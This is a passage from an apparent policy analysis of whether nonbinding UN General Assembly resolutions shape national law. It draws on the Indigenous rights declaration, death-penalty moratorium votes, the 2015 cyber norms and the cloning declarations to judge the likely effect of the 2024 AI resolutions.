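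In November 2019 British Columbia's legislature unanimously passed an act implementing the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The province's New Democratic government, which depended on Green votes, had agreed with the Greens to implement the Declaration, and First Nations leaders helped to draft the act. Canada's federal parliament passed a similar act in June 2021. Both acts reproduce the Declaration in full and require the government to bring its laws into line with it and draw up an action plan.

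| Place | Vote in 2007 | Legal step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belize | For | Supreme Court ruling, October 2007 | 5 weeks |
| Bolivia | For | Law 3760, November 2007 | 8 weeks |
| British Columbia | Canada against | Provincial act, November 2019 | 12 years |
| Canada | Against | Federal act, June 2021 | 13 years 9 months |

Australia, New Zealand and the United States also endorsed the Declaration in 2009 and 2010, but none of their national legislatures has passed an act like Canada's. All four countries first voted against the Declaration and then endorsed it within 20 months of one another, so its text cannot explain why only Canada legislated. Canada's domestic politics can explain the difference, which fits Deplano's conclusion.

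### What judges did with it

In Belize, Chief Justice Abdulai Conteh cited the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in a ruling that Maya villages owned their customary land. He considered it important that Belize had voted for the Declaration. But he relied mainly on the country's constitution and common law, so the villages would probably have won without it.

Canadian courts had to decide what the new acts meant. In February 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada stated that the federal act had made the Declaration part of the country's law. Judges in British Columbia disagreed about the provincial act in the Gitxaała Nation's challenge to the province's mining rules, which let prospectors register mineral claims online without anyone consulting the First Nations whose territory the claims covered.

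In 2023 the trial judge held that British Columbia's Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act had not brought the UN Declaration into the province's law. In December 2025 a majority of the Court of Appeal held that it had, and that the province's mining rules were inconsistent with the Declaration. Premier David Eby responded by promising to amend the act to limit the Declaration's effect.

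The case also suggests what might have happened without the Declaration. Although the trial judge rejected the arguments based on it, the Gitxaała won an important part of their case because Canada's constitution already obliges governments to consult Indigenous peoples. The province began consulting First Nations on new mineral claims in March 2025, months before the Court of Appeal ruled, so this policy changed without the Declaration's legal force. The appeal ruling may matter more for other laws, since it lets courts test any provincial law against the Declaration.

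### Calls to halt executions

Between December 2007 and December 2024, the General Assembly adopted ten resolutions calling on states that still had the death penalty to suspend executions, with a view to abolishing it. The first passed by 104 votes to 54, with 29 abstentions, and the tenth by 130 to 32, with 22 abstentions.

Abolition of the death penalty slowed after the first resolution in 2007, whereas a strong effect should have sped it up. According to Amnesty International, fewer than 50 countries had abolished the death penalty for all crimes in 1990, 91 had done so by the end of 2007, and 113 by the end of 2024. The total therefore rose by more than 40 in the 17 years before the resolution and by 22 in the 17 years after it. Amnesty recorded 782 executions in 2007 and 1,518 in 2024, excluding China, where the true figure is secret. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Iraq carried out nine-tenths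 of the 2024 total. However, the number of countries that executed anyone fell from 24 to 15.

The slowdown doesn't prove that the resolutions had no effect, because the countries that found it easiest to abolish the death penalty had already done so. But other causes explain the earlier wave better. In a 2008 study of abolition since 1950, the political scientist Eric Neumayer found that democracy and the example of neighbouring countries mattered most. In the 1990s, the Council of Europe also required new members to stop executions and commit to abolition.

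Votes in the Assembly are also a poor guide to what governments do. Daniel Pascoe and Sangmin Bae have studied the many states whose votes on these resolutions don't match their practice at home. Jamaica and Barbados, for instance, voted against the 2007 resolution although neither had executed anyone since the 1980s. Mongolia's vote does match its practice, but its policy changed first. Its president suspended executions in January 2010, and that December the country voted for the resolution, which it had previously opposed.

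### What copied words can show

Legislators attached the UN's text to the Canadian acts. This copying proves that the wording came from the UN, whereas statistics about constitutions can only make such a link probable. But as the mining case illustrates, the policy might have changed without the copied text.

Tracing borrowed wording can also miss influence. A parliament persuaded by the Assembly's resolutions could abolish the death penalty in one sentence that repeats none of their language.

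The General Assembly has adopted more than 18,000 resolutions, according to the study *What Are UN General Assembly Resolutions for?* People study the Universal Declaration and the Indigenous peoples' declaration partly because governments and courts took them up, so the two are not a fair sample for predicting what will happen to the AI resolutions.

Both declarations were also easier to copy. They consist of articles that state what rights people have, and a legislature can attach such articles to a statute unchanged. The AI resolutions make requests, which a ministry could more naturally paraphrase in a strategy than a legislature could enact. Any effect of the AI resolutions on law may also take a long time to appear. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 less than three years ago. Canada still officially opposed the 2007 declaration at the same point after its adoption, but later wrote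 it into law.

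## The record in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for the two AI resolutions. In 2018 the United States and a rival, Russia, got competing resolutions through the General Assembly within three weeks of each other. Diplomats have had eight years to deal with the result, and researchers have studied what governments did about the short list of nonbinding rules that both sides started from.

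### The eleven norms

In 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts agreed on eleven "norms" for how states should use information and communications technologies. Such groups meet in private and issue a report only if every member agrees. This one had members from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China. The experts said in their report that the norms were voluntary and non-binding, and that they do not prohibit anything international law otherwise allows. That December the General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote in resolution 70/237 and called on member states to be guided by it.

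| Norm | What a state should do |
|---|---|
| A | Cooperate with other states to make these technologies more secure |
| B | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| C | Not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| D | Consider how best to cooperate against criminals and terrorists online |
| E | Respect UN resolutions on privacy and human rights online |
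| F | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, in breach of its obligations under international law |
| G | Protect its own critical infrastructure |
| H | Respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack |
| I | Take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain secure |
| J | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly |
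| K | Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use its own to attack |

*A UN Effect?* (Pawlak and Rupp, 2026) classes eight of the eleven norms as positive commitments and three (C, F and K) as prohibitions. A security-minded government would want to do most of the eight anyway. The prohibitions are a better test of the UN's influence, since a government that wants to attack its rivals gives something up by observing them.

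Norm F has a large exception, however. A state breaches it only if the attack also violates its obligations under international law, so a government at war could argue that a strike on a power station was lawful. The norm also may not cover hackers who enter a water company's network and wait, because they have not damaged anything yet.

### Two resolutions in 2018

The next expert group ended in 2017 without a report, largely because its members could not agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks. In 2018 Russia brought its own draft to the Assembly. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, wrote that it included parts of a code of conduct that Russia and China had promoted at the UN since 2011. These parts gave states broad rights to protect their "information space", which an authoritarian government could use to justify censorship. Russia also wanted to replace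 the small expert groups with an open-ended working group that any member state could join.

The United States responded with a draft that kept the expert groups. In the debate, the American delegate said the Russian draft contained "a list of unacceptable norms", and the Russian delegate said the American draft served the narrow interests of Western countries, according to FCW's *U.S., Russia jockey to shape new global cyber norms* (2018). Some delegates regretted that two such similar drafts had gone to a vote, according to a United Nations press release.

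In 2018, the UN General Assembly adopted both drafts. Russia's became resolution 73/27, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, and the American one became resolution 73/266, *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security*.

| | 73/27 (Russia-led) | 73/266 (US-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 5 December 2018 | 22 December 2018 |
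| For | 119 | 138 |
| Against | 46 | 12 |
| Abstained | 14 | 16 |
| Body it set up | Working group open to all members | Group of 25 experts |
| That body's report | March 2021 | May 2021 |

The rivalry was sharper than the one over AI. The United States and nearly all of its European allies voted against the Russian text, and Russia and China voted against the American one. But since the UN has only 193 members, at least 64 must have voted for both. Those governments could apparently avoid choosing between Washington and Moscow, just as many states later co-sponsored both AI resolutions.

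### How the two processes converged

For two years the UN ran both groups at the same time, on the same subject and with many of the same governments. Each ended with a consensus report that reaffirmed the eleven norms and accepted that states might add others later. The working group recommended that states survey what they were doing to carry out the norms, and the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2021) wrote guidance on each norm. Late in 2021 the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports, which the Assembly adopted without a vote.

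The two groups could converge because the 2015 list already existed and neither side wanted to lose it. They agreed on much less beyond that list. A second working group met for eleven sessions between 2021 and 2025, and delegations spoke more than 800 times on the norms alone (Kastelic 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). Most states wanted to focus on carrying out the existing norms, while Russia, Cuba, Iran and a few others wanted new ones or a binding treaty. The group agreed on no new norms and put off finishing a voluntary checklist for the existing ones. Its final report leaves out the discussions on human rights and on how to identify attackers.

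The UN working group on cybersecurity agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, and the General Assembly endorsed the plan. Germany and other EU countries had worked to stop Russia from using the forum to negotiate a treaty, according to DGAP's *Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions*. The compromise lets the forum discuss how to carry out the existing norms while "recognizing that additional norms could be developed over time", so each side kept its position.

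The forum held its first meeting in March 2026, and Pawlak and Rupp report that the same dispute kept states from agreeing on an agenda for the plenary. The plenary still took place in July and ran to nine meetings, according to the transcripts of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first meetings of the forum's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. The forum decides by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. States can also object to the accreditation of companies and campaign groups, although companies run much of the infrastructure that the norms protect.

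The rival resolutions of 2018 each created a UN body, and those bodies led to a permanent one seven years later. But the Assembly has the power to create UN bodies, so this is weak evidence of its influence on national governments. That influence is easier to assess by looking separately at the language governments adopted, the institutions they built, and whether they held back from attacks.

### Language adopted

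No state spoke against the norms in the second working group, and many praised them, but far fewer have written down how they implement them. Pawlak and Rupp found that only five countries (Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom) had published papers linking their own measures to specific norms. Another twelve, all European, published a joint paper on norm C. Russia's paper refers to a different list of norms from the 2015 one. Rival texts can do this kind of damage because they allow a government to report that it complies with the UN's norms when it means its own preferred version.

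The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs a voluntary national survey in which states can record what they have done. States choose whether to publish their answers, and only Czechia, out of 193 UN members, has published them. Some others have filled in the survey privately, and Ghana and South Korea told the working group that it had helped them make policy at home. Russia and Iran opposed such tools.

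Even a full set of survey answers would be weak evidence of influence. UNIDIR asks states to list measures "consistent with" the 2015 recommendations, which could include a law from 2005. Officials also assess their own governments. The survey is more useful for finding out what a poor country lacks, since it includes questions about obstacles and gaps in capacity.

Governments have used the norms more pointedly when accusing each other. In April 2025 France publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for a series of cyberattacks, its first such accusation against a state, and said that Russia had violated the UN norms. Czechia has cited them in the same way, according to *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection from the British defence think tank RUSI. Because Russia's own expert had agreed to the norms, France's accusation was harder to dismiss as resting on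 a Western standard. But the United States and Britain had already been blaming Russia for attacks for years, and France could have made its accusation without the norms. Citing them changed the wording of the accusation and perhaps who was willing to support it.

Governments also disagree on what an accuser must prove. In the working group, Russia demanded "undisputable technical facts", while the 2021 experts had written only that states should substantiate their accusations. China, Cuba and Pakistan wanted an international body to identify attackers. No such body was created, so an accused state can still reply that the charge is political.

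### Institutions built

Most countries now have the basic policies and institutions that the norms call for. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted more than 130 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy and more than 130 with a working incident response team, which helps organisations contain and recover from attacks.

Much of the work on response teams and national strategies began before the UN norms. Americans set up the first response team in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled a large part of the early internet. In 2013, two years before the UN experts agreed on the norms, the European Commission proposed a law requiring every EU country to have both a strategy and a response team. Ransomware and other crime also gave governments strong reasons to improve their defences regardless of the norms, so the spread of strategies after 2015 is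 weak evidence of UN influence.

Pawlak and Rupp made the most detailed attempt to trace the norms into policy. They matched 55 activities from the EU's laws, strategies and agencies to the eleven norms, including a directive on the security of essential services, an EU cybercrime centre, and rules on exporting surveillance software. They found activities for every norm. The match was closest on protecting critical infrastructure and weakest on the prohibitions, partly because the EU leaves national security to its member states.

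Their method cannot show that the norms caused these measures, and they do not claim it does. They counted a measure if its aims matched a norm, whatever the reason for adopting it. The cybercrime rules they list under norm D go back to the early 1990s, and the cybercrime centre opened in 2013. EU institutions also rarely mention the UN when they explain these measures.

Pawlak and Rupp offer two readings of that silence. The norms may have had little effect because the EU was following its own priorities, or officials may have absorbed them so fully that they no longer think to cite them. The first reading is simpler and fits the dates better. The second is possible for some recent laws, but supporting it would require finding the norms in drafts or minutes from before officials stopped mentioning them.

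The EU's influence abroad also makes it harder to identify the UN's effect on national laws. The EU supported Malaysia's cybersecurity agency while the country was preparing its Cyber Security Act of 2024, and it helps governments in eastern Europe and the western Balkans align their laws with EU rules. A researcher who found a new law in Moldova that matched norm G might credit the UN for a change that came from the EU.

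A UN effect is more plausible in Southeast Asia. The governments of ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental association, subscribed to the eleven norms in principle in 2018. ASEAN's *Norms Implementation Checklist* (2025) lists practical steps for carrying out each norm and is meant to be usable by small states with few staff. The checklist started from the UN's list, which clearly shaped it. Following the checklist is also voluntary. Governments' budgets and staffing over the next few years should help show whether they are doing things they would otherwise have left undone.

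### Conduct restrained

The Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off the electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The hackers had been preparing for months, so the resolution came too late to stop them. But Russia's expert had accepted norm F that summer.

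In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world, disabling hospitals, ports and factories. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off users in Ukraine and across Europe. The EU, Britain and the United States also blamed Russia for that attack. In 2024 American agencies reported, and China denied, that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis.

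The United States and Israel have also faced accusations. During the 2018 debate, Iran accused them and others of many attacks on its critical infrastructure. In 2022, a group that many analysts link to Israel claimed an attack that stopped production at an Iranian steelworks.

The norms may still have restrained some governments. Attacks that officials call off usually stay secret, so the visible record is biased towards failure. A fair test would require knowing how many operations governments planned and then dropped, and why, which hardly anyone outside their intelligence services knows. The record does rule out the strong claim that states which accept a norm in the Assembly will then keep to it, since Norm F has not stopped the governments most able to break it.

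In one case of apparent restraint, China was under pressure from more than a UN text. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking to benefit its own companies, and the Group of 20 soon endorsed the principle. The security firm FireEye found that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen steeply by 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and the United States was preparing sanctions when Xi arrived for the 2015 talks. If the promise contributed to the decline, it did so alongside the threat of American penalties, much as American trade law backed the UN's ban on driftnets. By 2018 American officials were again complaining about Chinese hacking.

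### Are the norms empty?

Martha Finnemore, who co-wrote the account of how norms spread in a "cascade", and Duncan Hollis, an international lawyer, predicted much of this in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016). They use a standard definition of a norm, "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". From it they take four ingredients: a group that the norm applies to, some behaviour it requires, a reason to regard that behaviour as proper, and a shared expectation within the group that members will behave that way.

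By this definition, the experts who agreed on eleven sentences in 2015 did not create eleven norms, because they did not create a shared expectation. The sentences named a group (states) and described its behaviour, loosely in some cases, and the endorsement of the UN's members gave a reason to call that behaviour proper. But hardly any government that runs a power grid now expects its rivals to leave the grid alone because of norm F.

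Finnemore and Hollis argue that diplomats spend too much effort on what a norm should say and too little on the process that makes people accept it. That process can involve incentives, persuasion, or socialisation, in which states conform because they want to belong. A text is only an early step, and they warn that failure "may even be the dominant outcome".

Several of the critics are governments. Iran and Cuba told the working group that the 2015 experts were too few to speak for everyone. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua said that voluntary norms cannot keep the peace, and Russia added that they favour states with stronger cyber forces. Russia is also the government that others most often accuse of breaking the norms. Canada, Germany, the United States and others replied that states are failing to comply and a treaty would not fix that. If a country breaks a voluntary rule, that is some reason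 to doubt that it would keep a binding one.

Independent critics put more weight on the lack of consequences. Russia appears to have lost little international standing by sheltering cybercriminals, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, saw a "growing accountability deficit" in its review of 2023. The Carnegie Endowment also quotes Dave Aitel, a security researcher, who argued that the real obstacle is that "every government disagrees internally". Diplomats negotiate the norms, but military and intelligence agencies run the hacking operations and defend their freedom to act. A government can therefore sincerely support norm F in New York and breach it elsewhere.

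Defenders of the norms mostly make a more modest claim. The writers RUSI brought together argue that the framework gives states a common language for stating and enforcing their expectations, and that each resolution repeating its terms strengthens them. Laws against theft matter even though people break them every day, because they settle what counts as theft. The analogy is only partial, since a thief may go to prison and the officers behind NotPetya have stayed in Russia. Still, nobody disputes any longer that attacking another country's hospitals in peacetime breaks a rule the attacker's government accepted, and before 2015 no agreed list of such rules existed.

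### What this suggests for the two AI resolutions

A nonbinding text can survive rivalry between sponsors. The theory that competing soft-law texts weaken each other explains Russia's separate list of norms, but the two cyber processes ended by reaffirming the same eleven norms. The rivalry mostly just delayed agreement. The AI resolutions started from a better position, since no country voted against either and China's text reaffirms the American one.

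Each of the 2018 cybersecurity resolutions, however, set up a group with a deadline for its report, and governments that had voted against each other kept negotiating because the meetings were already scheduled. Neither AI resolution created a forum, so any convergence between governments had to wait for other UN bodies, which the United States and China later disagreed over.

The cyber record also suggests where resolutions on AI are most and least likely to affect national policy. Governments took up the UN's phrases first. They built institutions that suited them anyway, using the UN's list of norms to organise the work in Southeast Asia, but they gave up very little. The AI equivalent of norm F is paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265, on ceasing to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The cyber precedent gives little reason to expect a police force or intelligence service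 to drop a useful system because of that paragraph.

The comparison may be too gloomy for the rest of the American-led text. The norms that failed most visibly limited what governments themselves do in secret against their enemies. Testing, labelling and incident reports are mostly duties that a government would place on companies, and a ministry can impose them without restricting its spies. Companies will lobby against some of these duties, but governments have overcome that more ordinary obstacle in cybersecurity, where the EU now requires thousands of firms to report attacks.

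A survey like UNIDIR's could also use the 17 items in paragraph 6 of Resolution 78/265 as its questionnaire, provided that it asked when officials began drafting each measure and what they changed after March 2024.

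## The record in biotechnology

Nobody can be sure whether the cyber norms restrained governments, because governments hack in secret. Laws on human cloning are public, so it is easier to check what governments did after the General Assembly adopted a declaration on the subject in 2005. Governments were split over that declaration, but they had agreed on an earlier one with a clause on cloning, which the Assembly endorsed in 1998.

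### A treaty that became a declaration

Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. They put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and placed the resulting embryo in a ewe. Using this method to produce a human baby would be reproductive cloning. In therapeutic or research cloning, scientists make the embryo in the same way but take stem cells from it, which destroys it.

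In August 2001 France and Germany asked the Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning, a practice almost every government opposed. Both countries also banned research cloning at home (Reynolds 2008, *Will the UN revisit cloning?*), but they left it out of their proposal. Costa Rica, the United States and others wanted a treaty against both kinds. According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois 2017), some states feared that banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly approve research cloning, while states that wanted research cloning could not accept a total ban.

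In 2003 the Assembly's legal committee, in which every member state can vote, postponed the question by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. A year later it gave up on a treaty and took up an Italian proposal for a declaration.

The main request in that declaration is that states ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which makes the sentence a call for a total ban, or "to the extent that", which leaves each government to decide which forms are incompatible. The United Kingdom voted against the text because it could be read as calling for a total ban. South Africa relied on the second reading, called the language deliberately ambiguous, and said its plans for therapeutic cloning were consistent with the text.

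Belgium tried to replace the sentence in committee and lost by 52 votes to 55, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The Assembly adopted the declaration as resolution 59/280 on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent, so 44 percent of the members supported it. Germany, which voted in favour, had already complained in committee that the text could not win the support of half the members.

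Several governments immediately said that the declaration would not change their policies. The British delegate called it a "weak, non-binding political statement" that would not affect his country's support for stem cell research, according to the United Nations (2005). India, Japan and South Korea also said they would keep their existing policies, and China said it would continue to oppose reproductive cloning and strictly control therapeutic cloning. Belgium and Sweden had told the committee that they did not feel bound by the declaration.

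Some votes had little to do with cloning policy. Norway and Canada voted against the declaration, although they had already banned both kinds of cloning and even its strictest reading required nothing new of them. Norway's delegate objected that the declaration lacked consensus.

### National laws before and after

An annex to UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) gives the dates of cloning laws in 57 countries and territories. More than 40 of them had a measure against reproductive cloning before March 2005. Six had their earliest listed measure later, and five of those six measures had an obvious origin other than the declaration.

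| Country | Vote in 2005 | First listed measure | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Against | March 2005: bans human cloning | Congress passed the bill six days before the Assembly voted |
| Sweden | Against | April 2005: bans reproductive cloning, allows research cloning | Sweden told the committee in February that a law was planned |
| Czech Republic | Against | April 2006: bans reproductive cloning and making embryos for research | The country had already joined a binding European ban on reproductive cloning |
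| Portugal | For | July 2006: bans reproductive cloning | The same European ban |
| Chile | For | September 2006: bans cloning for any purpose | Senators had proposed the bill in 1997 |
| Algeria | Abstained | February 2008: bans all cloning | No earlier origin is apparent |

Algeria's law is the only ban that might exist because of the declaration, and Algeria did not vote for the declaration. The declaration may still have helped supporters of Chile's bill pass it after nine years, but someone would have to check the congressional debates for evidence.

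Other governments moved in the opposite direction. Australia banned all human cloning when it voted for the declaration, but in December 2006 its parliament amended the law to let licensed scientists clone embryos for research. Spain voted against the declaration and legalised a form of research cloning in 2007. Burundi voted for it, then passed a health law in 2018 that bans reproductive cloning and provides for a decree setting the conditions for therapeutic cloning.

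The United States had pushed hardest for a total ban, and its delegate called for national laws "without delay". Congress never passed a federal ban, though thirteen states had explicit bans on reproductive cloning in 2008. Russia also supported the text in committee. Its five-year moratorium on reproductive cloning ran out in 2007, and the government had not renewed it by September 2008, when UNESCO compiled the annex.

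So most states kept the policy they had before the vote, and those that changed it often moved away from the position they took in the vote. This is a rough, uncontrolled comparison. The annex leaves out guidelines and covers only three and a half years after the declaration, and nobody seems to have studied the declaration's effect statistically. But the comparison shows no large effect on supporters' laws, and one would probably have been visible.

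### What the reviewers concluded

Two UN bodies reviewed the declaration within four years. Tobin, Kuppuswamy and colleagues (2007) found in *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*, a report for the United Nations University, that more than 50 countries had banned reproductive cloning and none had legalised it. They saw this as strong evidence of a ban under customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow a practice and regard it as law. Research cloning was still a matter for each country. They recommended a treaty that banned reproductive cloning and left research cloning to governments, roughly as France and Germany had proposed in 2001.

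The United Nations University's *Expect birth of first human clone soon, says UNU report* (2007) reports that they also warned that, without an international prohibition, the International Court of Justice might find cloning a baby perfectly legal in some countries. This is in some tension with their case, because such a ruling would be unlikely if the customary ban were as strong as they suggested.

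A working group of UNESCO's committee of independent bioethics experts concluded in 2008 that a nonbinding declaration was "not sufficient" and recommended a convention. Government representatives feared a repeat of the Assembly's quarrel. The experts backed down in 2009 and recommended more dialogue, then asked again for a stronger instrument in 2010. When Germany and Brazil called a treaty premature that year, one expert asked why a treaty had been timely in 2001. UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011.

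In 2015 the experts again recommended a binding ban, and this time the government representatives found their advice "pertinent and timely". Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, reports that no drafting followed. She blames both the subject and the format of the meetings, in which the committees had little time for discussion and treated consensus as giving every member a veto.

None of these reviews measured whether the declaration had changed any country's law. The reviewers judged it inadequate mainly because it was nonbinding and ambiguous. The absence of cloned babies is not evidence that it worked, since cloning a human being would be difficult and dangerous in any case. The reviewers' most useful finding is that developing countries without cloning laws wanted guidance. An international text has the best chance of making a difference in those countries, but the declaration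 gave them little help because it contained a sentence with two opposite meanings.

### The 1997 genome declaration

UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in November 1997, and the General Assembly endorsed it without a vote in December 1998. Article 11 rules out practices that violate human dignity, such as reproductive cloning. It names a specific practice and uses "shall", and Linos and Pegram found that governments were more likely to adopt wording of this kind. The article doesn't mention research cloning, which is probably why everyone could agree to it.

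More than 30 of the laws in UNESCO's annex date from the seven years between the two declarations, but the cloning of Dolly the sheep explains many of them better than the first declaration does. Argentina's president banned cloning research in March 1997, within weeks of the news about Dolly, and Denmark and Peru passed laws that summer, all before UNESCO had adopted its declaration. The Council of Europe also opened a binding protocol against human cloning for signature in January 1998, and Slovakia copied the protocol's wording into its health law.

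A few documents do refer to the genome declaration. In 2001 the city of Buenos Aires adopted it by law as its guide to regulating human genome research. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, quote a Cuban rule that allows additional uses of genetic data only if they are compatible with the declaration, and a code of ethics in which Antigua and Barbuda's medical council endorses the declaration's position on cloning. They quote nothing that cites the 2005 declaration, but they were studying genome editing and were not looking for references to it.

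These are small effects on the text of local rules. They show that officials used the genome declaration, but not that any government gave up something it wanted to do. In Antigua, the declaration may have filled a gap where the doctors had no rule of their own.

### Rules on editing embryos

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made genome editing much easier after 2012. Heritable editing means changing an embryo, egg or sperm and using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibit heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permits it. Twenty-three countries prohibit laboratory-only editing of embryos, 11 permit it, and most have no policy on it.

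Much of this near-agreement is due to binding law. The tables list the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that prohibits changes to the genome of a person's descendants, for 29 of the 75 countries. For at least ten of them, the treaty is the only prohibition listed.

The survey counts what documents contain, though they differ greatly in force. It counts both guidelines and criminal statutes as prohibitions, and includes countries that ban heritable editing only because they ban all research on embryos. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) told a critic that they had not tried to examine each policy in its national context.

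More recent efforts have also been voluntary. The World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021 and recommended a review after three years. No review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He had tried to make the girls resistant by altering CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells.

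Ethical principles that two Chinese ministries issued in 2003 already prohibited implanting a genetically modified research embryo in a womb, but they carried no criminal penalty. Scientists also had a norm against it. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

The General Assembly came closest to a request in a paragraph of the cloning declaration that called on states to prohibit genetic engineering techniques "that may be contrary to human dignity". China had voted against that declaration. The genome declaration, which China had accepted, names cloning but not editing. Since there was no clear UN rule, the case doesn't test whether one would have stopped He. It does test a clear national guideline and a clear professional consensus, neither of which carried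 a penalty, and He ignored both.

Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost immediately. The organisers of the 2018 summit, which opened days after news of the gene-edited babies broke, repeated that the risks were too great for clinical trials, but thought it was time to plan a responsible path towards them. Prominent researchers, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, who helped invent CRISPR editing, later called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

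Prosecutors had to rely on an existing offence, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. China then passed binding laws on work with human genes and embryos. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research in this area to obey the law and not to harm people's health, violate ethics or damage the public interest. Since March 2021 the criminal law has punished anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

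China made reproductive cloning a crime sixteen years after it voted against the cloning declaration. Its delegate had described a policy against reproductive cloning in 2005, but China turned that policy into a criminal statute only in response to a domestic scandal. The new offence is also closer to the ministries' 2003 principles than to anything the Assembly adopted.

### How the AI resolutions compare

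The two biotechnology declarations differ in several ways that could explain why officials used one and mostly ignored the other. The table compares both declarations with the AI resolutions.

| Condition | Genome declaration (1997) | Cloning declaration (2005) | AI resolutions (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at adoption | Unanimous | 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions | No vote on either |
| Clarity on what to prohibit | Names reproductive cloning | One phrase with two opposite readings | Names no system or use |
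| Support from the profession | Near-agreement that cloning a baby was unsafe | Many scientists wanted research cloning | Developers have no licensing body to enforce a shared view |
| Funders and journals | Some could refuse money or publication | The same, but many funded research cloning | Little hold over companies |

Negotiators reached consensus on the AI resolutions by leaving out military AI, just as they had on the genome declaration by leaving out research cloning. Britain voted against the 2005 cloning declaration and announced that its policy would not change, whereas no state asked for a vote on either AI resolution. That consensus is an advantage, but it is much weaker than a promise to act.

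The AI resolutions are closer to the cloning declaration in clarity. Most of their requests are vague, but not open to two contrary readings. The exception is paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265, which asks states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Each government decides which of its systems, if any, this covers, much as it decides which forms of cloning fall under the cloning declaration's "inasmuch as" clause.

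Because doctors need a licence, Chinese prosecutors could bring a charge of practising medicine without one when no law on gene editing existed. Most countries let anyone build an AI system, so a prosecutor dealing with a reckless developer would need some other law.

Legislatures can enforce a norm through spending laws without banning the practice outright. The United States has no general ban on making embryos for research, but Congress has barred federal funding for it since 1996. Its spending laws also forbid the Food and Drug Administration to acknowledge an application for a trial of heritable genome editing, so no such trial can legally start. Journals can refuse to publish unethical research, and He Jiankui never got his study of the twins into one.

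Controls on funding and publication have limits even in biotechnology. He Jiankui raised his own money, according to Chinese investigators, and journal editors could reject his work only after the girls were born. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also raise their own money, and they can release a product without a journal's approval. To have similar control over them, a government would have to use something they need from it, such as public contracts or permission to sell their products.

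## What the United States, China and the Assembly did after 2024

If a nonbinding resolution changes national policy, the change should be easiest to see in the government that led it. The United States and China had each written their own preferences into the 2024 resolutions, so they had less to change than other countries. But ten months after the Assembly adopted the US-led resolution, 78/265, the United States had a new president who opposed international rules on AI.

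### Ten months of agreement

At first, American policy matched the resolution closely. On 28 March 2024, a week after the Assembly adopted it, the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess AI systems that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any system that lacked the required safeguards by 1 December. This requirement is close to paragraph 5 of 78/265, on ending the use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

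The dates are misleading, though, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had instructed the budget office to write that memorandum, and the office had published a draft that November. The same order explains most of the other matches. After it was issued, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release.

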